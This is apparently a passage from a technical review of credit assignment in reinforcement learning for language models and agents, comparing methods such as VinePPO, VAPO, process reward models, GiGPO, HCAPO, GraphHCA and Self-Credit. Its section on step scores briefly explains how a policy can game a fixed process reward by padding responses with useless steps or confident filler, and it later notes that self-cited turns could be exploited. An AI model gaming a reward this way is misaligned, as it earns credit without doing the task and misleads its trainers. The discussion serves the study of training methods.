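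The example applies only when the action matches a switch that the text does not show. This can happen in logs of people or other systems that had more information than the logs contain, or when the training record leaves out something the model saw. But a policy that chooses at random based only on the recorded text could not keep matching the switch. Its random choices then serve as an experiment, and enough attempts from the same history would show which action does better on average. In practice, though, a history of 50 turns hardly ever recurs word for word, so training usually includes only one continuation from it.

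### When outcome scores are enough in theory

Theorists have asked how many more trajectories a learner needs if it sees only outcomes instead of a reward for every step. Their answers range from a modest factor to an exponential one. Much of this work concerns offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner must find a better policy using only a fixed set of trajectories from an existing one.

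In the most favourable result, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*) prove that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in the horizon H. Their learner fits a per-step reward function so that its sum over each trajectory matches the recorded outcome. It then uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards and runs an ordinary offline algorithm on them.

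Errors in a fitted reward can cancel out. The reward could be 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at another and still predict the totals correctly. A new policy that took only the first of these steps would then look better than it is. Jia and colleagues show that such errors stay limited if many trajectories pass through the same states. Each state then connects many different earlier steps to many different later ones, so errors that cancel in one combination affect the predicted total in another.

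The proof assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward function is among the candidates the learner considers (realisability), and that the data cover the states and actions the new policy would visit. Coverage is measured by the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often that state and action appear together in the data.

Suppose a task has 50 steps, with one state per step and two actions in each state, and the data come from a policy that chooses at random. A new policy that always takes the first action takes it only twice as often as the random policy does at each step. But the new policy produces the same trajectory every time, and the random policy produces that trajectory with a probability of one in 2⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. The theorem is powerful because it needs the data to cover only the actions at each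 step, not whole trajectories.

This advantage largely disappears for language models. If the state is all the text so far, two trajectories that differ in one early token never share a state again, and the last state contains nearly the whole trajectory. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a preference-training method, that coverage of states and actions essentially reduces to coverage of trajectories in this case. The theorem still holds, but its coverage ratio can grow exponentially with length. To benefit from the result, a learner would have to recognise when different texts amount to the same situation, such as two routes to the same state of a program.

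Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that when coverage is good, a learner with outcome labels needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories to come within ε of the best policy, where H is the number of steps in the task. The known lower bound with step rewards is H³/ε², so outcome labels add a factor of H, or 50 for a 50-step task, ignoring constants. Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can avoid this extra factor, even in a simple chain with two actions per step, so it comes from compressing H rewards into one number. Besides coverage and realisability, their algorithm requires completeness, meaning that its set of candidate value functions can also represent the results of its own updates.

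Learning can take far more data when the outcome is not a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie prove that when a trajectory counts as a success only if every step succeeds, an offline learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories for a task of H steps, even with a coverage ratio of at most 2. Similarly, a combination lock with 50 two-way switches has about 10¹⁵ combinations, so a random attempt almost never opens it, and a failed attempt rules out only one combination. With feedback on each switch, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that learners that collect their own data can learn efficiently from outcomes under a suitable coverage condition, but that in some problems outcome feedback is exponentially worse than feedback on each step.

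Mathematics and software tasks are often more like the lock than the sum. Emadi examined 50 solutions to school mathematics problems written by a language model and found that 16% had a wrong final answer even though at least four fifths of their steps were correct. However, 2^H applies to a policy that guesses. The agent in the 50-turn example gets each turn right with probability 0.9, so it needs about 190 attempts per success rather than 10¹⁵. With a good base model, the number of attempts still grows exponentially with the number of turns, but by a factor of about 1.1 per turn instead of 2.

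### How far back the outcome reaches

Emadi's main result concerns a single step. Suppose someone wants to tell from final outcomes whether step t was good or bad, and everything after it works the same way in both cases. Later steps blur the difference, because good and bad states can lead to the same next state. Emadi measures the blurring with a number η between 0 and 1, the largest share of the statistical difference that can survive one step. After the remaining H − t steps, at most η^(H−t) of the original difference Δ² is left, and the number of outcomes required grows at least in proportion to 1/(η^(H−t) Δ²). Turned around, this gives a critical horizon, the greatest distance from the end at which n outcomes can still reveal the quality of a step:

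H_crit ≈ ln(n Δ²) / ln(1/η)

With a million outcomes, Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, the critical horizon is about 110 steps. Lowering η to 0.7 reduces it to 32. Doubling the number of outcomes at η = 0.9 adds fewer than 7 steps.

This looks incompatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem, but Emadi attributes the difference to coverage. In long processes where each step may fail, the coverage ratio grows exponentially, so the polynomial guarantee no longer applies. The tests in Emadi's proof also use only the outcomes, while Jia and colleagues' learner observes the states and actions in each trajectory as well. It can therefore compare trajectories with different actions in the same state.

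The critical horizon of a task changes with the policy, because η depends on the policy. In the 50-turn example, a mistake at the first turn reduces the chance of success to zero. A correct first turn leaves it at only 0.9⁴⁹, or 0.6%, because a later turn usually goes wrong, so it takes hundreds of attempts to see the difference. If each later turn goes right with probability 0.99, a correct first turn gives a 61% chance of success, and a handful of attempts is enough. Early steps therefore become easier to judge as the policy gets better at later ones.

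Other ways of counting give smaller gaps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds that training a verifier for a task of H steps takes about H/ln H times as many labelled examples with outcome labels as with step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) proves that in supervised learning, the number of examples needed does not depend on the length of the reasoning if the learner sees all of it. If the learner sees only final answers, the number can stay constant, grow linearly with length, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the class of functions to be learned.

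None of these theorems describes PPO or GRPO. The upper bounds from Jia and colleagues and from Ren and Xie apply to learners that reconstruct a reward for every step from the whole dataset, which GRPO does not do. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap between outcome and process supervision in practice is probably due to the algorithms rather than a lack of information in the outcomes. For language models, that conclusion depends on whether the assumptions about coverage and summed rewards hold.

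## Can a critic or extra sampling find the step that mattered?

Extra sampling can often find the decisive step in a short mathematical solution, but it takes a lot of computation. The critics that researchers have tested are much worse at finding it, although some still improve training considerably. Both approaches estimate the probability that the model will reach a correct answer from a given point. A step's credit is the change it makes in that probability.

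### The probability of success, step by step

Suppose a model has to find the average speed of a train that travels 60 km at 30 km/h and another 60 km at 60 km/h. The correct answer is 40 km/h, because the 120 km take 3 hours. The model solves this problem in 40% of its attempts. In one failed attempt it writes the following steps and then answers 45.

1. The first part takes 2 hours.
2. The second part takes 1 hour.
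3. The average speed is the average of 30 and 60.
4. (30 + 60)/2 = 45.

The probability of success after these steps is 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. It stays above zero after step 3 because the model sometimes detects the mistake and starts again.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success afterwards | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Change in that probability | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.1 |
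| PPO's advantage with a perfect critic and λ = 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Reward minus the average reward | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Only the row of changes assigns most of the blame to step 3. The last three rows give the same gradient when averaged over many attempts, but the changes usually give a less noisy estimate of it.

The probabilities depend on the model as well as the solution. For a model that always caught this mistake, step 3 would cost nothing.

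### Replacing the critic with fresh continuations

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested whether PPO's critics can estimate these probabilities. They trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. As a reference, they sampled 256 continuations from each step and calculated the fraction that succeeded. For the 7B model on MATH, the share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the reference rose during training, but only to 65%. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point, and for most of training the critic picked the best one about as often as random guessing would.

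These critics were well trained by the usual measure, explained variance, which is the share of the differences in value that their predictions account for. They scored between 0.7 and 0.9. But a critic can score well by recognising which problems are easy, even if it cannot tell a good step from a bad one within a solution.

VinePPO removes the critic. At each step, it has the model continue the text nine times and uses the success rate of those continuations as the value. It then credits every token in a step with the value after that step minus the value before it. The model does not train on the continuations.

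One problem defines f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x and asks for g(4). The model started to compute f(4) instead of finding the x for which f(x) = 4. VinePPO scored that step −0.6 and each later step zero.

These estimates are unbiased but noisy. In the train example, with nine continuations sampled before step 3 and nine after it, the estimate of the 0.3 drop would have a standard error of 0.19. In a simple fraction problem, VinePPO gave −0.3 to one correct step and +0.4 to the next. An estimate between the two steps that was too low by chance could produce this pattern, because it is added when scoring the first step and subtracted when scoring the next.

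Even so, 70–90% of VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the reference. Many steps must have had a success probability close to 0 or 1, where nine continuations nearly always agree. (If the true value is 0.5, nine continuations can never come within 0.05 of it, since the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9.)

The table compares VinePPO with PPO on MATH.

| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
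|---|---|---|
| Seconds per training step, PPO | 80 | 312 |
| Seconds per training step, VinePPO | 380 | 583 |
| Reduction in steps needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in total time needed to match it | 3.0 times | 1.5 times |

VinePPO also reached higher accuracy than GRPO and RLOO with the same number of training responses, although it generated far more text because of the continuations. The PPO and VinePPO runs differed only in how they estimated values, so comparing them gives good evidence that better credit assignment helps.

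The responses in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens. A solution with ten steps needs about 90 continuations, and longer reasoning increases both the number of steps and the length of each continuation. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, used 100 GPU-hours to estimate values this way for 30 competition problems, with up to 40 segments per response. Cutting the continuations short would save computing, but they found that this discards many that would have reached the right answer.

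### Making critics work on long reasoning

A critic needs no extra continuations, so several groups have tried to repair it. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) investigated why PPO fails on long reasoning. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B with ordinary PPO, its responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

They traced part of the problem to the critic's starting point. Developers often initialise the critic from a reward model, which has learned to score finished responses and gives low scores to unfinished ones. The critic's predictions therefore rise as a response gets longer, whatever the response contains. PPO treats each rise as progress. Early tokens have more of these rises ahead of them, so they get larger advantages, and the model learns to answer without much reasoning.

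VC-PPO addresses this problem with value pretraining, which keeps the policy fixed at first and trains the critic on the outcomes of the policy's responses. It also uses λ = 1 for the critic and a slightly lower λ for the policy. With a context limit of 8,000 tokens, PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. Using λ = 1 for the policy as well reduced VC-PPO's score to 29.4%.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, extended this method and scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 50 for DAPO from the same pretrained model. Without value pretraining, VAPO scored 11. It sets the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(0.05L) for a response of L tokens, which is 0.8 for 100 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. A token's advantage then depends mainly on how the critic's predictions change over roughly the next 5% of the response. The critic accounts for only part of the lead over DAPO, because VAPO also trains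 the model to imitate its own correct responses and scored 54 without that.

Other groups found more ways a critic can fail. *EasyPPO* (2026) found that ignoring responses cut off at the length limit, as DAPO does, distorts what a critic learns, so it removes those responses only from the policy's data. According to *EVPO* (2026), the sign of a critic's explained variance reliably predicts whether the critic helps or hurts. A negative value means the critic predicts worse than a constant guess. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) proposes a critic that reasons in text before giving an estimate.

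In the largest test, *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 397 billion parameters. They found that the starting policy's responses are poor data for pretraining a critic. In their 35-billion-parameter model, only 5.0% of responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct at first, compared with 61.8% late in training. A critic pretrained only on early responses would have few examples of successful long reasoning, so they pretrained theirs on responses from policies of different strengths.

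| Model | Strengthened GRPO | S3AC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 29.5 | 31.4 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| Intern-S2-397B | 85.1 | 87.3 |

The scores are averages over several benchmarks, and the benchmarks differ between models. At 35 billion parameters, part of the gain came from using the critic to choose prompts of medium difficulty, but S3AC still scored 79.0 without this selection. Each update took 27–40% longer than with GRPO. Shen and colleagues did not test agent tasks or systematically repeat training runs with different random seeds.

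The critic made a larger difference when the model produced only one response per prompt, so there was no group average to use as a baseline. At 35 billion parameters, S3AC scored 80.9 and REINFORCE++ scored 70.4. In long failed responses, S3AC's advantages were close to zero on hard prompts and strongly negative on easy ones. A critic can therefore help just by predicting how hard a prompt is. But S3AC also beat GRPO when the group average already reflected prompt difficulty, so predicting difficulty probably does not explain all of its benefit.

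### Why a useful critic can still miss the step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, sampled continuations at fixed fractions of each response to measure how the success rate changed, then checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction. The directions matched 50.3% of the time early in PPO training and 45.9% at the end, close to chance. In one response, the false claim "The only solution is x=0" reduced the success rate by 0.99, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

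Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B-Base. The measured values often jumped between neighbouring steps, while the critic's predictions stayed almost flat. They attribute this partly to the critic's training loss. Every position in a response has the same target, the final reward R, so the average squared error splits into two parts:

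average of (V_t − R)² = (average V − R)² + variance of V within the response

In the train example, the true probabilities after the four steps are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and R is 0. A critic that predicted these probabilities exactly would have a mean squared loss of 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.085, which is their squared mean plus their variance. A critic that predicted 0.25 everywhere would miss the mistake entirely but have a lower loss, 0.0625.

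Over enough responses, the true probabilities, rather than flat predictions, minimise the loss, because the same early steps sometimes lead to success. But each response pulls the critic's predictions for its tokens closer together, and neighbouring tokens strengthen this effect because the critic represents them in nearly the same way. Li and colleagues therefore trained the critic on only three widely spaced positions per response. This reduced its error within responses by 11–36%, depending on the position, and improved the policies trained with it.

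Wang and colleagues changed the form of the prediction instead. By Bayes' rule, a step changes the log-odds of success by

log [P(step | success) / P(step | failure)]

where both probabilities are conditional on the text before the step. Step 3 in the train example reduces the odds from 0.4/0.6 to 0.1/0.9, a factor of six, so the model is six times as likely to write it in an attempt that will fail as in one that will succeed. TPPO's critic outputs one such change per token and adds them up.

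With the policy held fixed, this raised directional agreement from 51.1% to 53.9% in cases where the measured change was larger than its noise. Mathematics scores were higher than with PPO, by 7.0 points on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 8.4 points on the 8-billion-parameter one. The improvement in agreement is small compared with these gains, so part of the gains may come from something other than finding the right step.

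### Using step scores as rewards

A process reward model is a network trained to score each step of a solution. For its training data, people can mark steps as right or wrong, or developers can label steps automatically by sampling continuations and checking how often they succeed. This sampling happens before policy training begins, so it takes less compute than VinePPO. But the labels reflect the model that wrote the continuations, and the policy moves away from that model as it trains.

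Errors in a process reward can do more damage than errors in a critic. With λ = 1, a wrong prediction from the critic only adds noise. A process reward is part of the total that the policy maximises, so the policy can increase that total by exploiting errors in the process reward.

Suppose a process reward model gives 0.9 to every step that looks correct, and a correct final answer earns 1. A correct four-step solution earns 4.6 in total. A response with twenty true but useless statements and a wrong answer earns 18.

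Rewarding the change in score at each step removes the incentive to add steps, because the changes add up to the last score minus the first. But individual steps can still get the wrong credit. If the sentence "This is easy to verify" raises the score from 0.4 to 0.9 without affecting the real probability of success, it gets +0.5 each time. When the attempt fails, the final answer gets the penalty. A critic can correct this mistake if it keeps training on outcomes, but a fixed process reward model will keep making it. DeepSeek avoided trained judges for reasoning tasks because of the risk that the model being trained would exploit them.

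In June 2026, Ielanskyi and colleagues at Johannes Kepler University Linz published a method for deriving step scores without training a separate model.

1. It divides a finished response into segments at markers such as line breaks, then merges segments in which the model had little uncertainty about the next token.
2. At each boundary, it calculates how likely the model would be to give the known answer if it stopped reasoning there. This requires no new text.
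3. It also calculates how likely the model would be to write a reference solution from that point, as a rough estimate of how promising further reasoning is.
4. Each segment receives a share of the reward according to how much it changes these probabilities.

The method normalises the shares, so adding segments does not increase the total. After 500 training steps on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method scored higher than GRPO on four of five benchmarks. It scored 90.8% against GRPO's 85.0% on AIME 2024, but 58.3% against 60.0% on AIME 2025. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so each of these differences amounts to fewer than two problems. Training took 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as GRPO.

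The method can underestimate the value of the model's progress when the model takes a valid route that differs from the reference solution, because that progress may not make the reference solution more likely. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge this bias and assume that such routes are rare, which is more plausible for a short calculation than for a proof or a program.

### Weighting tokens without estimating value

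Some methods keep GRPO's single advantage for the whole response but give certain tokens more weight. This takes little extra compute, but the weights are only proxies for credit.

One proxy for how much a token mattered is entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. This is reasonable because a token that the model was certain to write cannot change the probability of success. But higher entropy does not always mean more credit. An even choice between "so" and "thus" has an entropy of 1 bit and usually doesn't affect the answer, while a 1% chance of dropping a minus sign has an entropy of only 0.08 bits but can decide the result. Entropy also doesn't show whether the chosen token helped or hurt.

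*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces HICRA, a method that gives extra weight to planning phrases such as "let's try a different approach". The researchers collected phrases of three to five tokens from successful solutions, used Gemini 2.5 to identify those that guide the reasoning, and added missing ones by hand. They chose planning because models first became confident in their calculations, and later improvements coincided with more varied planning phrases. This correlation does not show that the phrases caused the improvements.

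HICRA changes the advantage A of each planning token to A + 0.2|A|. In the earlier group with 2 successes out of 8, this raises the advantages of planning tokens from +0.75 and −0.25 to +0.90 and −0.20. If a planning phrase appears once in each response, its ordinary advantages cancel, but its HICRA advantages add up to 2 × 0.90 − 6 × 0.20 = +0.60. HICRA therefore encourages planning language even when it makes no difference to success, because the added weight depends on the type of phrase and not on whether the plan worked. HICRA outperformed strong baselines on several models, which suggests that this encouragement can be useful.

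A third proxy is counterfactual sensitivity, the change in a token's probability when the model receives extra information about the outcome. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) tested it by scoring the same response twice, once with a statement that it was correct and once with a statement that it was incorrect. Most of the affected tokens moved in the same direction both times. If the changes indicated credit, a helpful step should have become more likely in the first case and less likely in the second. The largest changes occurred in interchangeable wording, while tokens with the content of the problem changed less.

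The method proposed there, CSCR, therefore gives less credit to the most sensitive tokens. It keeps the direction set by the verifier and the total amount of credit. With the same number of updates, it outperformed GRPO on long mathematical reasoning. But a token's sensitivity to the hint does not measure how much success depends on that token, which is what credit should reflect.

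## How is credit assigned turn by turn in agent tasks?

Most recent methods for agent tasks compute each turn's credit from the group of attempts that GRPO has already sampled. Sampling fresh continuations, as VinePPO does in mathematics, would require restoring the environment mid-attempt. Zhang notes that resetting a container, browser or codebase takes seconds to minutes each time.

Giving every turn the same credit can visibly harm an agent's behavior. Zhang describes experiments with the training framework RAGEN (2025) in which agents trained with GRPO ended up repeating the same tool call with the same parameters. The score for the whole attempt did not distinguish useful exploration from repetition. An older remedy, ArCHer (2024), trains a critic to predict the value of each whole message and uses the predictions as rewards for the tokens in that message. The methods below need no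 critic, and most of them adjust GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt at each turn.

Researchers test methods for assigning credit turn by turn mainly on the benchmarks ALFWorld and WebShop. ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text, with up to 50 turns per task. WebShop simulates an online store in which the agent usually has 15 turns to find and buy a product.

### A two-turn example

Suppose an agent has two turns to find a pair of scissors. It first goes to the kitchen or the bedroom, then opens one piece of furniture there. One pair is in the kitchen drawer and another is in the bedroom desk. The kitchen cupboard and the bedroom wardrobe contain no scissors.

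In a group of 8 attempts, 4 go to the kitchen, and 3 of these open the drawer. The other 4 go to the bedroom, and only 1 of these opens the desk. Half of the attempts succeed, so GRPO gives +1 to both turns of every success and −1 to both turns of every failure.

Going to the kitchen was the better choice for this model because it usually opens the right furniture there. But GRPO penalises that choice in the attempt that opened the cupboard, and rewards going to the bedroom in the attempt that opened the desk.

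### Comparing actions at repeated states

GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization, 2025) compares turns that start from the same situation. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds on GiGPO, describes the procedure:

1. Compute GRPO's advantage for each whole attempt.
2. Collect all turns in the group at which the environment showed the agent the same observation.
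3. For each of these turns, take the final reward, discounted by the number of turns that were left, and subtract the average for the collection. On ALFWorld, also divide by the standard deviation.
4. Add the result to the advantage from step 1 with a fixed weight.

In the kitchen, 3 of 4 attempts succeeded, so opening the drawer gets a turn-level advantage of +0.58 and opening the cupboard gets −1.73. But at the first turn, GiGPO makes the same comparison as GRPO because all 8 attempts start in the same state, so the failed kitchen attempt again gets −1 for going to the kitchen.

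GiGPO treats turns with identical observations as the same situation. But an agent in a kitchen may or may not have searched the drawer already, and this affects what it should do next. HGPO (2026) therefore also compares the recent history of each turn. On WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HGPO succeeded in 78.1% of tasks and GiGPO in 73.2%.

A bigger problem is that a state may occur only once, which leaves nothing to compare it with. Many attempts in a simulated house pass through the same room, but two attempts on the open web rarely use the same search query or reach the same page.

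*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested GiGPO on tasks of this kind. On GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and other tools, Google's small open model Gemma4-E4B scored 23.4% before training, 34.3% after GRPO and 13.3% after GiGPO. On BrowseComp-Plus, which requires repeated searches in a fixed collection of documents, GiGPO beat GRPO with Qwen3-32B (38.2% against 33.3%) but not with Qwen3-8B (26.1% against 27.7%). The lack of repeated states may plausibly explain GiGPO's poor results, but the experiment did not isolate this cause.

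### Credit in hindsight

Hindsight credit assignment, an idea from 2019, starts from the outcome. It compares how often the policy takes an action in the attempts that succeed with how often it takes that action overall:

ρ(s, a) = h(a | s, success) / q(a | s)

Here q is the policy's probability of action a in state s, and h is the probability of the same action given that the attempt later succeeded. In the scissors example, the agent went to the kitchen in half of all attempts but in three quarters of the successful ones, so the ratio h/q is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. For the bedroom it is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

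Counting is rarely a practical way to estimate the ratio, because there are only a few attempts and countless possible messages. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, which uses the model itself to estimate it. HCAPO adds the successful final state to the prompt and recalculates the probability of each action the agent took. This scoring pass generates no new text and took 8.3% of training time.

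HCAPO's weak point is its denominator, which should be the action's ordinary probability. That probability is the average of the action's hindsight probabilities over all possible outcomes, and HCAPO cannot compute it. It divides instead by the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the same attempt, which is a different quantity.

Suppose an attempt contains a routine action, whose probability is 0.9 with or without the hint, and a decisive action, whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3 with the hint. The true ratios of the probability with the hint to the probability without it are 1 and 3. HCAPO instead divides both hindsight probabilities by their average, 0.6, and gets 1.5 and 0.5, so the routine action receives more credit. HCAPO sets negative turn-level credit in successful attempts to zero, which prevents a penalty for the decisive action but does not give it the credit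 it should receive.

HCAPO also multiplies the ratio by the final reward. If a failure scores zero, the ratio has no effect in failed attempts, so it gives the agent no credit for sensibly going to the kitchen before choosing the wrong cupboard.

HCAPO still did much better than GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop. Its agents also learned to finish WebShop tasks in about 5.8 turns, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. The evidence from search question answering is weaker. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Tan and colleagues report an average of 48.3 over seven datasets, against 47.2 for GiGPO and 38.5 for Search-R1. But the seven scores they list for HCAPO average 47.3, which reduces the lead over GiGPO to 0.1 points. With a 3-billion-parameter model, they report an average of 44.3, but the listed scores average 43.5, against 42.1 for GiGPO.

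### From hindsight to success probabilities

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, show that in some tasks there is no need to estimate the hindsight probability. By Bayes' rule,

h(a | s, success) = q(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

Dividing both sides by q(a | s) removes the policy's probability of the action:

ρ(s, a) = P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

Two assumptions simplify this further. Each action must lead to exactly one next state, s′, and the probability of success must depend only on the current state, not on how the agent got there. If Φ(s) is the probability of success from state s, then P(success | s, a) is simply Φ(s′), and

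ρ(s, a) = Φ(s′) / Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 0.5 at the start, 0.75 in the kitchen and 0.25 in the bedroom. Going to the kitchen has a ratio of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, the same as we got by counting. Opening the drawer then has a ratio of 1/0.75 = 1.33.

A critic is trained to predict Φ, and VinePPO estimates it by sampling new continuations. Under these assumptions, looking back from the outcome adds no information beyond the success probabilities, so the practical problem is estimating them with little compute.

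GraphHCA merges identical states from all the attempts in a group into one graph. It gives the goal a value of 1 and failure a value of 0. Every other state's value is 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it, weighted by how often the attempts moved to each. This calculation is repeated until the values settle, which always happens, even if the agent returned to earlier states. Merging states discards the number of turns taken, so the factor of 0.95 serves to penalize detours.

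The credit for a turn is log Φ(s′) − log Φ(s), where each probability is set to at least 0.01 to keep the logarithm finite. GraphHCA standardises this credit across all turns that leave the same state and adds the result to GRPO's advantage. The table shows the totals for the scissors example, with the turn-level part given a weight of 1 in both GiGPO and GraphHCA.

| Attempt | Number | GRPO, both turns | GiGPO, turn 1 | GraphHCA, turn 1 | GiGPO and GraphHCA, turn 2 |
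|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, drawer (success) | 3 | +1 | +2 | +2 | +1.58 |
| Kitchen, cupboard (failure) | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2.73 |
| Bedroom, desk (success) | 1 | +1 | +2 | 0 | +2.73 |
| Bedroom, wardrobe (failure) | 3 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1.58 |

GiGPO scores each trip to the kitchen by what happened in that one attempt, so it penalises the trip in the attempt that opened the cupboard. GraphHCA does not penalise that trip, because it scores the kitchen using all four attempts that went there.

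A related method, GraphGPO (2026), scores a state by its shortest observed path to the goal. It would rate the kitchen and the bedroom equally, since each is one turn from a pair of scissors. Zhu and colleagues tested this difference on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model by replacing GraphHCA's average over next states with the best next state. GraphHCA's success rate fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, close to GraphGPO's 91.0%. Scoring a state by how often the policy succeeds from it therefore appears more useful than scoring it by how close it is to the goal.

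GraphHCA's bookkeeping took 0.14 seconds per training iteration, or 0.06% of the total. But it needs repeated states as much as GiGPO does, and a turn gets no turn-level credit if no other turn starts from the same state. Its other assumptions also fail in many real tasks. If a website times out at random, GraphHCA penalizes the agent's request because the next state looks bad, even though the request didn't cause the timeout. And if the agent remembers a long history, its chance of success depends on more than the current state. The agents in these experiments remembered only their two most recent turns.

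IGPO (2025) uses nearly the same formula without requiring states to recur. Zhang describes its credit as the change in the log probability of success from one turn to the next, as estimated by a trained verifier or the language model itself. The credit is therefore only as accurate as that estimate.

### Using the model's uncertainty

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes GACA, which keeps GiGPO's two advantages but varies their weights from turn to turn. GACA gives the turn-level advantage more weight when the model assigned low probabilities to the tokens in its message.

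GACA takes a weighted average of the turn-level advantage and the advantage for the whole attempt. The weight on the turn-level advantage is 0.5 + 0.25c, up to a maximum of 1, where c is the average negative log-probability per token in the turn's message divided by the average for the whole attempt. A turn of average surprise gets a weight of 0.75, and one at least twice as surprising gets 1.

The reasoning is that uncertainty often indicates a real choice between actions, where a local comparison is most useful. The researchers checked this on 32 pairs of turns, each pair from the same ALFWorld attempt, by sampling 32 new messages at every turn. Two messages from the same turn led to different actions 17.9% of the time at the more surprising turns and 10.4% at the less surprising ones. Surprise is therefore some evidence of a choice but, like token entropy in reasoning, it does not show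 whether the choice matters.

The best evidence for GACA comes from controlled runs on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Weight on the turn-level advantage | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (whole attempt only) | 85.9 |
| 1 (turn level only) | 84.6 |
| 0.5 for every turn, the best fixed mixture | 93.1 |
| GACA's weights, shuffled among the turns of each attempt | 88.5 |
| GACA's weights | 96.9 |

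Shuffling the weights changes only which turns they apply to, so the 8-point drop suggests that their placement matters. However, the averages cover three evaluations of a trained model, not three training runs, so some of the differences could be due to luck in training. The calculation takes only 0.09 seconds of an iteration that lasts about 372 seconds. GACA still depends on GiGPO's repeated states for its turn-level advantage.

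### Using the turns that the model cites

Self-Credit, which Yin and colleagues at Meta published in October 2026, is designed for long searches in which states rarely repeat. Whenever the text reaches 16,384 tokens, the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier history. It must also list the decisive turns, usually two to five. At the end of the attempt, it does the same for the last stretch.

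These citations alone would be easy to exploit, for example by citing every turn. Self-Credit therefore compares them across the 16 attempts at the same question. It matches turns by what they found rather than by the state they started from. Two searches match if at least 60% of the documents returned by either search were returned by both. For example, two searches that each return 8 documents match if they share 6, because 6 is 60% of the 10 different documents they returned together.

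The method then multiplies GRPO's advantage for each turn by a weight.

| Turn | Weight in a successful attempt | Weight in a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Not cited | 1 | 1 |
| Cited in both successes and failures | 1 | 1 |
| Cited in at least 2 successes and no failures | 2.5 | – |
| Cited in at least 2 failures and no successes | – | 1.5, falling to 1 during training |
| Any other cited turn | 1.5 | 1 |

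If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, GRPO gives each successful attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each failed attempt −0.58. A search that two successful attempts cite and no failed attempt cites gets +4.33, while an uncited search in the same successful attempts gets +1.73. The weights never change the sign of an advantage, so a good search in a failed attempt still gets a negative one. GraphHCA can cancel this penalty.

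Self-Credit assumes that the model can identify its decisive turns and that each turn contributes independently to the outcome. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption is only approximate, because opening a document depends on the search that found it.

Self-Credit was compared with several methods on BrowseComp-Plus, including SUPO and ECHO. Like Self-Credit, SUPO lets the model summarise its history, but it gives every turn the same credit. ECHO keeps selected turns instead of a summary and credits those turns when an attempt succeeds.

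| Method | Qwen3-32B, accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.3 | 27.7 |
| SUPO | 36.9 | 32.1 |
| ECHO | 41.4 | 32.1 |
| Self-Credit without comparison across attempts | 41.0 | 28.9 |
| Self-Credit with random citations | 38.6 | 32.5 |
| Self-Credit | 47.0 | 40.6 |

SUPO is the fairer baseline, because some of the gain over GRPO comes from the summaries. Self-Credit scored 10.1 points higher than SUPO with the larger model and 8.5 points higher with the smaller one. When the smaller model relied on its own citations without the comparison across attempts, it did worse than SUPO. The test set has only 83 questions, so one question is worth 1.2 points, but the scores are averages over three seeds.

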